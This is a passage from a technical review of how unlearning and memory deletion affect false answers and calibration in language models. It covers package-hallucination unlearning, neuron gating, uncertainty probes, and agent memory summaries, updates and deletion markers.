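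To separate these explanations, an experimenter could remove some facts about each person from a model and keep the rest, for example removing someone's occupation but keeping their birthplace. The experimenter would train the model to refuse questions about some of the removed facts, as ConfQA does for facts a model never learned well, then test it on the other removed facts and on the kept ones. Suppose the model refused 90% of the questions about occupations. If it also refused 90% of those about birthplaces, it would have learned to react to the person, but if it refused only 10% of them, its refusals would track what it knows. Forced-choice questions with shuffled options would check that the model had lost the removed facts and kept the others.

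The experimenter should also give the same refusal training to a copy of the model that still has every fact. If that copy refused just as often, the training examples would be causing the refusals, regardless of what the model knew.

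## Forgetting used to correct errors and to teach uncertainty

Unlearning usually targets accurate information in a model, but researchers have also used it on a model's errors to make false claims less likely. Others apply unlearning to a temporary copy of a model, then use that copy to teach a system to recognize uncertainty. Neither use requires removing true facts from the finished model.

### Suppressing a false answer

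The effect of suppressing a false answer depends on what the model would say instead. Suppose a model says an author was born in London when she was born in Brussels. The model may have learned a false association with London but also have partly learned the right answer. Or it may have no information about her birthplace, and London is its most likely guess. The table uses invented percentages and assumes that training removes London without changing the ratios between the other replies.

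| Reply | False association, before | False association, after | Missing fact, before | Missing fact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Brussels (right) | 30 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Other cities | 5 | 12.5 | 35 | 87.5 |
| "I don't know" | 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 |

Suppressing a false answer reduces false answers from 65% to 12.5% when the problem is a false association, but only from 95% to 87.5% when the fact is missing, because the model then gives its next guess. Suppressing a true answer increases false answers, as in the earlier example where Brussels was the answer to forget.

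Deletion can therefore correct an error if the model already holds the right answer. Yu and colleagues' rough estimate for Llama 2 suggests that this may be common. If the model lacks the fact, someone has to supply it, by editing the model or giving it a source, or train the model to say that it doesn't know.

The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) similarly distinguishes a false link, such as the one between the author and London, from a general tendency to invent. It recommends unlearning for errors that researchers can identify precisely, and retrieval, checking or better reasoning for the rest. It also warns that a model trained only to block a false answer may start refusing related questions that it could answer correctly. If researchers insert a correction instead, the old link may reappear when the model reasons in several steps. A model corrected to say "Brussels" might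 still answer "the United Kingdom" when asked in which country the author was born.

### Invented software packages

Programming assistants sometimes tell users to install packages (bundles of ready-made code) that don't exist. An attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name, which security researchers call slopsquatting. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) presents "adaptive unlearning", a method intended to make models invent packages less often.

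Package names suit this approach because software can check them. The model writes code for a task, then lists the packages that the code requires and others that would be useful. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and labels any name that is missing as invented. The training loss treats real names, invented names and all other tokens differently:

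loss = 1.00 × ordinary loss (real names) + 1.25 × NPO loss (invented names) + 1.00 × ordinary loss (other tokens)

The first term makes the model more likely to repeat the real names it has produced, and the NPO term makes the invented ones less likely. The last term keeps the rest of the model's output stable. When the researchers left it out, coding ability dropped sharply and the model sometimes generated text without stopping.

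Nobody can list every name a model might invent, so the procedure searches for new ones as it goes. The current model answers a set of prompts, trains on the labelled answers several times, and then answers again. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it. With six rewordings of each prompt, 3.9% of the names were invented, compared with 10.7% with none. (Another passage in the paper gives 12.7%.)

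In one example, a user asks for a high-performance web framework that supports two standards, WSGI and ASGI. At first, the model favours "wsgi" and "asgi", which the software labels as invented packages. During training, the probabilities of these invented packages fall towards zero, while those of two real packages, uvicorn and wsgiref, rise from near zero to near certainty. The real names come from the model's own answers, so this resembles the false-association case in the table, where a better answer was already available.

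Spracklen and colleagues tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of package names that each model invented and its average score on four coding tests.

| Training | Invented, 7B | Coding, 7B | Invented, 16B | Coding, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 67.0 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2 | 67.0 | 13.8 | 77.4 |
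| NPO | 14.2 | 66.1 | 17.6 | 76.2 |
| Adaptive, without suppressing invented names | 12.1 | 68.1 | 24.1 | 64.0 |
| Adaptive, without reinforcing real names | 12.4 | 68.7 | 7.1 | 62.0 |
| Adaptive, full method | 2.6 | 68.6 | 6.1 | 73.2 |

The full method cut the share of invented names by 88% in the smaller model and 78% in the larger one. The smaller model's coding score rose slightly, but the larger model lost about 4 points overall and 8 on HumanEval, one of the four tests. Plain gradient ascent halved the larger model's invented names with almost no loss in coding score. When training suppressed invented names without reinforcing real ones, the smaller model still invented 12.4% of names. This fits the idea that deletion works better when training also specifies a replacement.

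This is direct evidence that unlearning can reduce one kind of false output, but the test was narrow. The researchers trained on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many inventions, and tested on 40 rewordings of them. The results show that the improvement holds when the prompts are reworded, but they don't show whether it extends to new programming tasks.

The check also tests only whether a package exists, so a model could pass it by recommending popular packages that don't suit the task. For example, wsgiref is a basic reference implementation that comes with Python, and is poorly suited to building a high-performance framework. The paper doesn't report how many names the models listed, or how often they said they knew of no suitable package.

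Spracklen and colleagues describe the method as surgical because the smaller model's predictions changed about 18 times as much on package questions as on code. But its predictions on general instructions changed about 70% as much as on package questions, so the training may have affected much more than package names.

The method needs an automatic check, so it is limited to subjects such as software, bibliographies and formal proofs. Spracklen and colleagues exclude open-ended factual claims for this reason. The check can fail if an attacker registers an invented name before the researchers copy the index. It then labels the name as real, and the training reinforces it.

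Models that describe images can be trained with a looser check. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image, to find objects that a description mentions but the image probably doesn't contain. Training then reverses the usual loss for those objects and keeps it for objects that match the image well.

### Tracing unsupported text to neurons

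Most factual claims can't be checked against an index like PyPI, but software can compare them with documents. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, use this comparison to find unsupported passages, then look for the neurons that help produce them. Their main aim is to find material to unlearn, and they treat confident but unsupported text as a possible sign that the model has memorised something it shouldn't have.

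They begin with 512 prompts on which the model is uncertain and the retrieved evidence is weak. Each token in the model's answers receives a score:

hallucination score = σ(a × (1 − evidence support) + b × disagreement − c)

The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and a, b and c are constants. A separate model rates how well the documents support the words around the token. To measure disagreement, the researchers run the model eight times with random parts switched off, average the probability it gives the token, and subtract the average from 1. They mark a token as hallucinated if its score is at least 0.6.

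For each marked token, the method estimates how much each neuron contributed to the token's probability. In each layer, the 1% of neurons with the highest scores each get a "gate", a number that controls how far to turn the neuron down. Training adjusts only these gates, a few thousand numbers in a model with 7 billion parameters. It lowers the probability of the unsupported tokens while keeping the model's predictions on other text close to the original.

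A second checker, which the researchers had not used to find the passages, judged 27.1% of the original model's output unsupported, compared with 11.8% after the edit. The figure was 14.5% when a fifth of the evidence used to guide the edit was contradictory or outdated. These results suggest that the edit reduces unsupported text, but they don't show whether the model gave more correct answers, made fewer claims or refused more often. The edited model refused 19.1% of questions about material it was meant to forget and 3.4% of harmless questions, but the paper gives no refusal rates for the original model.

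In a separate experiment on unlearning harmful replies, the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose only from 43.1 to 43.4. Removing bad memories should help on such a test, so such a small gain is weak evidence that the method makes models more truthful in general.

The evidence that the selected neurons matter is stronger than the evidence that they store a particular memory. Restoring the original activity in those neurons brought back 62.8% of the behaviour that the edit had targeted, compared with 8.7% for the same number of other neurons in the same layers. But when the researchers repeated the selection with different random seeds, only about 43% of the neurons selected in either of two runs were selected in both. The researchers also haven't released their code, so others can't easily check the results.

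The scoring formula doesn't reliably separate false memories from missing facts. A model that has firmly memorised a false birthplace repeats it consistently, which lowers the disagreement part of the score. A guess that changes with each attempt, like DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai's birthday, would raise it. The method can therefore select guesses as well as false memories, and turning down the neurons behind one guess doesn't give the model the right date. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that missing knowledge and unsupported errors may need better evidence, retrieval or knowledge editing instead of deletion.

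### Using forgetting to train a probe

The other use of forgetting is meant to improve estimates of how reliable a model's answers are, without changing the answers themselves. A probe that predicts whether an answer is correct needs examples of wrong answers. Strong models get nearly all the questions in older tests right, so a probe trained on those tests learns to rate every answer as likely to be correct. New hard questions are expensive to write. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $120,000.

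In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) create the missing examples by making a copy of the model worse at easy questions. They apply a small amount of gradient ascent to the copy, using 11,679 multiple-choice questions from SciQ, an easy science dataset. They stop early so that the copy becomes less certain but stays similar to the original and doesn't completely forget the facts.

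The copy then answers 1,000 easy questions. Half are SciQ questions outside the unlearning set, and half are common-sense questions from a dataset the copy had not unlearned, included to provide examples of confident answers. The researchers train a probe to predict from the copy's hidden states whether each answer is correct. They then use the probe on the original model, whose weights they never changed, so the model that answers users keeps all its knowledge. The experiment therefore supports using forgetting to train a probe, but not deploying a model that knows less.

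Hager and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model while it produces the probe's training examples. Dropout needs no unlearning and uses much less computation. They assumed no hard questions were available, so they chose the strength of each method by how widely the probe's confidence varied on easy questions.

They tested the probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 12B. The hard tests were 198 questions from GPQA and the science, health and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The easy test was ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The table shows results for probes that read the hidden state after the answer. "Ordinary" means a probe trained on the unaltered model.

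| Test | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, ordinary | ECE, unlearning | ECE, dropout | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, unlearning | AUROC, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Llama | 24.7 | 0.551 | 0.306 | 0.179 | 0.685 | 0.532 | 0.624 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | 55.1 | 0.399 | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.574 |
| GPQA | Gemma | 32.3 | 0.610 | 0.324 | 0.533 | 0.486 | 0.417 | 0.529 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama | 36.6 | 0.455 | 0.212 | 0.100 | 0.741 | 0.631 | 0.708 |
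| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 | 68.0 | 0.261 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.683 | 0.719 | 0.655 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma | 52.6 | 0.406 | 0.176 | 0.274 | 0.732 | 0.676 | 0.694 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama | 92.9 | 0.054 | 0.066 | 0.199 | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.791 |
| ARC-Easy | Phi-4 | 97.9 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.181 | 0.838 | 0.719 | 0.878 |
| ARC-Easy | Gemma | 97.1 | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.014 | 0.771 | 0.780 | 0.762 |

Both methods greatly improved calibration on the hard tests. Dropout did better for Llama and Phi-4, and unlearning did better for Gemma. On easy questions, dropout made calibration much worse for Llama and Phi-4, while unlearning had a noticeable cost only for Gemma. Unlearning may therefore be the better choice if most questions will be easy. (The paper lists identical ARC-Easy results for Phi-4's two unlearning probes, one reading the state before the answer and one after it, so one set may be a copying error.)

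The probes did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across both kinds of probe, unlearning raised AUROC in only 4 of 12 comparisons on the hard tests, and dropout raised it in 6. Hager and colleagues compare the effect to rescaling a model's confidence after training, but achieved without the hard questions that rescaling usually needs.

The main measure is the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and giving every answer 50% confidence scores 0.25. The unlearning probes beat the ordinary ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, but they scored worse than 0.25 in 10 of 12. The dropout probes scored worse than 0.25 in 8. On ARC-Easy, the unlearning probes scored between 0.020 and 0.066, far better than constant 50% confidence would, so they have learned something useful. On a hard test,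 though, the probes often do worse than constant 50% confidence.

### Does artificial uncertainty resemble the real kind?

Hager and colleagues argue that it does, because a probe trained on the altered copy is better calibrated on questions that are hard for the original model. This is some evidence of a shared internal pattern, since a probe that had learned only to detect the damage from unlearning should have remained confident on an undamaged model.

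However, the ordinary probes were so overconfident on hard questions that almost anything that lowered their confidence there would have improved calibration. The probe's confidence may reflect how difficult a question looks rather than whether the model's answer is right. This could also explain the result of a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, in which unlearning raised AUROC from 0.687 to 0.748 on a mixture of GPQA and easy ARC questions. A probe can raise its AUROC on such a mixture just by giving lower confidence to the harder GPQA questions.

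The researchers also trained probes to recognise ambiguous questions, where the uncertainty comes from the wording rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. These probes had better Brier scores than the ordinary ones in 8 of 12 comparisons, though their AUROC often fell. They also beat the unlearning probes in 4 of 12. Unlearning was more reliable overall, but these results show that a probe's score can improve even when it is trained on the wrong kind of uncertainty.

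All the tests were multiple choice, so the results may not carry over to open questions. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, and the model only has to select it. For an open question, such as someone's birthday, the model has to produce the answer itself and may be uncertain in a different way. As noted earlier, probes trained on one kind of question often fail on another. A partly unlearned fact may also leave traces in the model that a fact it never learned would not.

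The assumption that hard questions are unavailable is also less convincing for factual recall than for science exams. Even the most accurate model on the October 2026 revision of AA-Omniscience missed about a third of the questions, so developers can still find real errors to train a probe on.

### From better confidence to fewer false statements

None of these studies shows that the same system both makes fewer false statements and has better confidence scores. Spracklen et al. and Zhang et al. measured false or unsupported output, but not whether the edited models' confidence matched their accuracy. Hager et al. improved confidence scores but left the model's answers unchanged, so it gave as many wrong answers as before.

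A developer could use the unlearning probe to reduce false answers by making the system abstain when the probe's confidence is low. Llama, for example, answered 36.6% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. If nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, the ordinary probe's average confidence was about 82% and the unlearning probe's about 58%. A system that answered only when confidence was above 75% would probably decline many more questions with the unlearning probe, and so give fewer false answers.

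But the ordinary probe was better at ranking Llama's right answers above its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.741 against 0.631. If the developer raised the ordinary probe's threshold until both systems answered the same number of questions, it would probably let fewer wrong answers through. The developer would need some hard questions with known answers to find that threshold, so artificial uncertainty is most useful when a developer has no such questions and must set the threshold in advance.

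## Limits on conversation and agent memory

People also ask chat assistants about details from earlier conversations, such as the time of a dentist appointment. The answer isn't in the model's weights or a database of world facts, so the system must have kept something from those conversations. The most direct source is the context window, the text that the model can read at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, software often replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Many assistants also save short records, such as "dentist, Tuesday at 3", and add the relevant ones to the context in later conversations.

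### Following a changed appointment

Suppose a user says she is seeing the dentist on Tuesday, then says a few days later that the dentist has moved the appointment to Thursday. The table shows where a system can go wrong before it answers a question about the appointment, and what it could flag.

| Step | Possible failure | What the system could flag |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | It never saves the appointment, or saves a guess that the user didn't confirm | Who made the claim |
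| Summary | It keeps "dentist appointment" and drops the day | That it left out the exact time |
| Update | It keeps Tuesday, or keeps both days | When the user gave each day |
| Recall | Its search returns the Tuesday record, or nothing | A conflict, or an empty search |

A summary can lose the day entirely. *KVMem* (2026), which describes a system for very long agent histories, puts the problem formally. If C(H) is the summary of a history H, two different histories can have the same summary:

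C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

In one history the dentist moved the appointment to Thursday, and in another to Friday, but both summaries read "the dentist moved the appointment". No model can work out the day from that summary. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose exact values and exceptions first.

According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), an agent (a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps) can keep its full history in storage while the model receives only a shortened version. *You don't need long context* (2026) therefore proposes keeping every message and letting the model look up the ones it needs.

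But nothing may prompt the model to look. *RAMPART* (2026) describes a memory system in which removed content leaves no trace, so the model can't distinguish a removed detail from one it never received. If the user asks about the dentist, the model might reply, "You haven't mentioned an appointment," which is a confident false statement about the conversation even though it doesn't invent a date.

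Summaries can also add claims that nobody made. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 26,881 summary entries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. A judging model found no source for 17.9% of all entries and 67.7% of the tasks listed as still to do. The judging model was strict, so these are upper estimates. In 29 of the 35 failed runs analysed, the action that caused the failure followed a specific summary entry, and only 4 of those entries had support. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary listed the task as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title.

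### Questions about things the user never said

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about long simulated chat histories. Thirty of them assume something the user never said, and the right response is to admit that the information is missing. Each of these thirty changes the abstention score by more than three points, so the score is imprecise. They are also only 6% of the test, so a system could fail all of them and still score 94% overall.

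*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses many more such questions. Of its 3,467 questions, 828 ask about things the simulated users never mentioned, and another 769 contradict something they said. The researchers simulated conversations with 20 users and gave the conversations to several memory systems that developers can add to an assistant. They checked storage, updating and answering separately. GPT-4o answered the questions from each system's records and also graded the answers.

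A longer version of the test has the same questions but adds a lot of irrelevant conversation. Each table cell gives the result for the shorter version, then the longer one. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| System | Details stored | Right | False | Unanswered | False, of not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43 → 3 | 53 → 28 | 19 → 17 | 28 → 55 | 41 → 24 |
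| Mem0-Graph | 43 → 2 | 55 → 32 | 19 → 22 | 26 → 46 | 43 → 32 |
| Memobase | 15 → 6 | 35 → 34 | 30 → 29 | 35 → 37 | 46 → 44 |
| Supermemory | 42 → 53 | 54 → 54 | 22 → 22 | 24 → 24 | 48 → 48 |
| MemOS | 74 → 82 | 67 → 64 | 15 → 17 | 18 → 19 | 46 → 47 |

The two Mem0 systems stored almost nothing from the longer conversations, so they serve as an unintended test of severe memory loss. Both guessed less often when they lacked the right answer. For Mem0, the share of questions it didn't get right grew by a factor of 1.5, but its guessing rate fell by a factor of 1.7, so false answers dropped slightly. For Mem0-Graph, the guessing rate fell by a factor of only 1.3, and false answers rose. The systems became much less useful but hardly more misleading, because nearly all the lost right answers were replaced by admissions of not knowing or by omissions. The added conversation may also have affected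 the answers in other ways.

Mem0 had 3% of the details but still answered 28% of the questions correctly. Many of those correct answers were probably refusals, because about a quarter of the questions concern things the users never mentioned.

Comparing different systems gives a less favourable picture of small memories. On the shorter test, Memobase stored the least and gave the most false answers, while MemOS stored the most and gave the fewest. But MemOS also saved 55% of the false details that the simulated assistant had mentioned and the user had not confirmed, compared with 19% for Memobase. (Some of the researchers who built this test also developed MemOS.)

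Updating was the weakest step. On the shorter test, the systems missed between 37% and 94% of changes, partly because they had never stored the original detail. They recorded an incorrect change about 1% of the time or less. If an appointment moved, the systems would therefore more often have no record of it or keep the old details than record wrong new ones.

In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) scripted facts about fictional users and then generated conversations from them, which makes errors in the answer key less likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 972 answers with each memory system, about histories of up to nine weeks. The most accurate system, which combines a permanent store of facts and their sources with a short summary, gave 124 false answers and wrongly abstained 8 times. A system that retrieves records by similarity gave 165 false answers and wrongly abstained 98 times. The most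 accurate system gave fewer false answers, but they made up 94% of its errors, compared with 63% for the similarity-based system.

The difference in totals depends on the grader. When a model from another developer regraded the answers, it marked answers to 23–24% of the questions as false for each of the four memory systems. Spencer has released the most accurate system as software, so independent tests would be useful.

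A stricter instruction can make a model decline more questions, including answerable ones. In *EdgeMem* (2026), an instruction to answer only from retrieved evidence made the model better at declining 446 unanswerable questions, but the model also declined 28% of 1,540 answerable ones.

Not all test designers value such caution. *Memanto* (2026) treats refusals on ambiguous questions as a flaw in testing and uses prompts designed to reduce them. This could reward the guessing that Kalai and colleagues criticise. *WorldMemArena* (2026) instead counts confident wrong answers separately from "I don't know".

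### Keeping less

The clearest evidence for deleting memories comes from outdated ones. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models three-option tasks, such as booking a user's usual airline. The models chose correctly 35–37% of the time with no stored note, about the same as guessing. When given an outdated note, they followed it 92–100% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 0–4%.

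An outdated note was therefore worse than none. Deleting it can turn a near-certain error into a guess, but the models still chose wrongly about 64% of the time without a note. Because they could not abstain, the experiment does not show that deletion leads a model to abstain rather than guess.

Hu and Ramachandran also tested models that had both the outdated value and the current one. They compared leaving both values unmarked, labeling them with dates and sources, and removing the outdated value. The table gives accuracy in percent.

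| Parameters (billions) | Unmarked | Dates and sources added | Outdated value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 49 | 79 | 95 |
| 1.7 | 43 | 72 | 100 |
| 4 | 37 | 90 | 100 |
| 8 | 41 | 95 | 100 |

Removing the outdated value worked best, but the researchers already knew which value that was. A real assistant has to work that out and will sometimes delete the wrong one.

Removing irrelevant text also helps. On LongMemEval, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when given only the conversations containing the evidence, and 60.6% when given the whole history of about 115,000 tokens. Here too, Wu and colleagues could choose the right conversations because they knew the answers.

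Deleting by age is simpler, but it removes evidence along with clutter. In Min and Chen's tests of agents on the AppWorld benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 84% of tasks with its full history, 77% with summaries and 53% with only the most recent text. One system Spencer tested deletes records to stay within a size limit. Its accuracy on the earliest facts fell from 96% after three weeks to 72% after nine, while a model that read the full transcript stayed at about 99%. These figures measure successes, so some failures may have been refusals rather than false answers.

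### Dates, sources and confidence

A system that can't tell which records are wrong could attach evidence to each one. The record of the dentist appointment might include the date of the conversation, the person who gave the information and a confidence score. Dates and sources helped every model in the table above, but a misleading date can make a model trust outdated information. The largest model Hu and Ramachandran tested ignored outdated notes when nothing made them look recent, but followed them up to 100% of the time when they looked newer than the current information. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why wrong dates misled them more.

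Labeling a claim also may not stop a model from stating it as fact, as Spencer found with claims marked "unconfirmed." In a small test with six deceptive emails, a system that stored their contents as plain statements repeated three of the claims, while one that stored each as a claim by a named sender repeated none.

Software can instead filter memories by confidence before the model reads them. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) describes a memory system for a coding agent that can withhold doubtful memories. Without that option, its rate of inserting wrong memories rose from 0% to 17.5%. Min and Chen's method deletes summary entries that have no source. It increased the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1–8.9%. Neither result measures false answers to users.

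Expiry dates suit appointments, which stop mattering once the day has passed, but other details are harder to classify. In Spencer's tests, only 75% of the facts checked were put in the right durability class. One system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and an entry about a passing cold then replaced it. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) uses a more cautious deletion rule. A language model sorted 7,073 kinds of medical memory, and the rule protects the 3,715 it rated as uncertain as well as the 509 that must never be forgotten.

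When a detail changes, a system can also keep the old value inside the new record, as in "Thursday, moved from Tuesday". In Spencer's study, a system that did this answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly. A system that kept separate dated versions answered 72 correctly, because the old versions exposed the model to outdated values again.

### Marking what is no longer stored

If an assistant finds no record of an appointment, the user may never have mentioned one, or the system may have deleted the record. A marker such as "appointment record deleted on 12 May" would let the assistant reply "I no longer have that" instead of "You never told me".

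Some memory systems already keep traces of old or deleted records for other purposes. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, which tags old versions of a record and leaves them out of normal searches but keeps them for auditing. The system in *Stashbird* (2026) empties some deleted entries but leaves them in place to connect the remaining ones. In principle, a model could use either kind of trace to detect that information is missing.

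Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a marker in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They planted random codes in 50 conversation histories and compared ways of deleting them. Deleting only the original message left the code recoverable from a summary in about 20% of cases. Replacing the code with "[REDACTED]" in both the messages and the summaries reduced this to zero, as did rewriting the summaries or deleting the code everywhere.

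The score depends only on whether the model's reply contains the exact code. A model that invents a different code gets the same score as one that admits the deletion, so the experiment can't show whether the marker makes the model more honest. There appears to be no published controlled test of whether deletion markers reduce false answers.

In such a test, the experimenter would ask the model the same question about a detail in four cases: the user never gave it, the system deleted it without a trace, the system deleted it and left a marker, or the system still holds it. The experimenter would count right answers, invented answers and false claims that the user never gave the detail. The marker would be useful if it reduced both kinds of false statement without making the model refuse questions about details the system still holds.

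Markers can also compromise privacy by revealing what someone wanted to remove. "Oncology appointment deleted" discloses most of the secret. Even a vaguer marker shows where something was deleted, and the surrounding text may reveal what it was. *MemCut* (2026) tested whether deleted secrets could be recovered from the remaining text, using 456 invented secrets, each with related evidence elsewhere in the memory. After researchers deleted the message that disclosed a secret and ten more chosen by a language model, 39–76% of the secrets were still recoverable.

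A less specific marker protects the user but is less useful. For example, "One record deleted" doesn't show whether the record was about the dentist. A developer could instead drop individual markers and have the assistant give the same reply after every empty search: "I have no record of an appointment, but I may not have kept everything you told me." That reply is true whether the user deleted the appointment or never mentioned it, and it doesn't reveal which.
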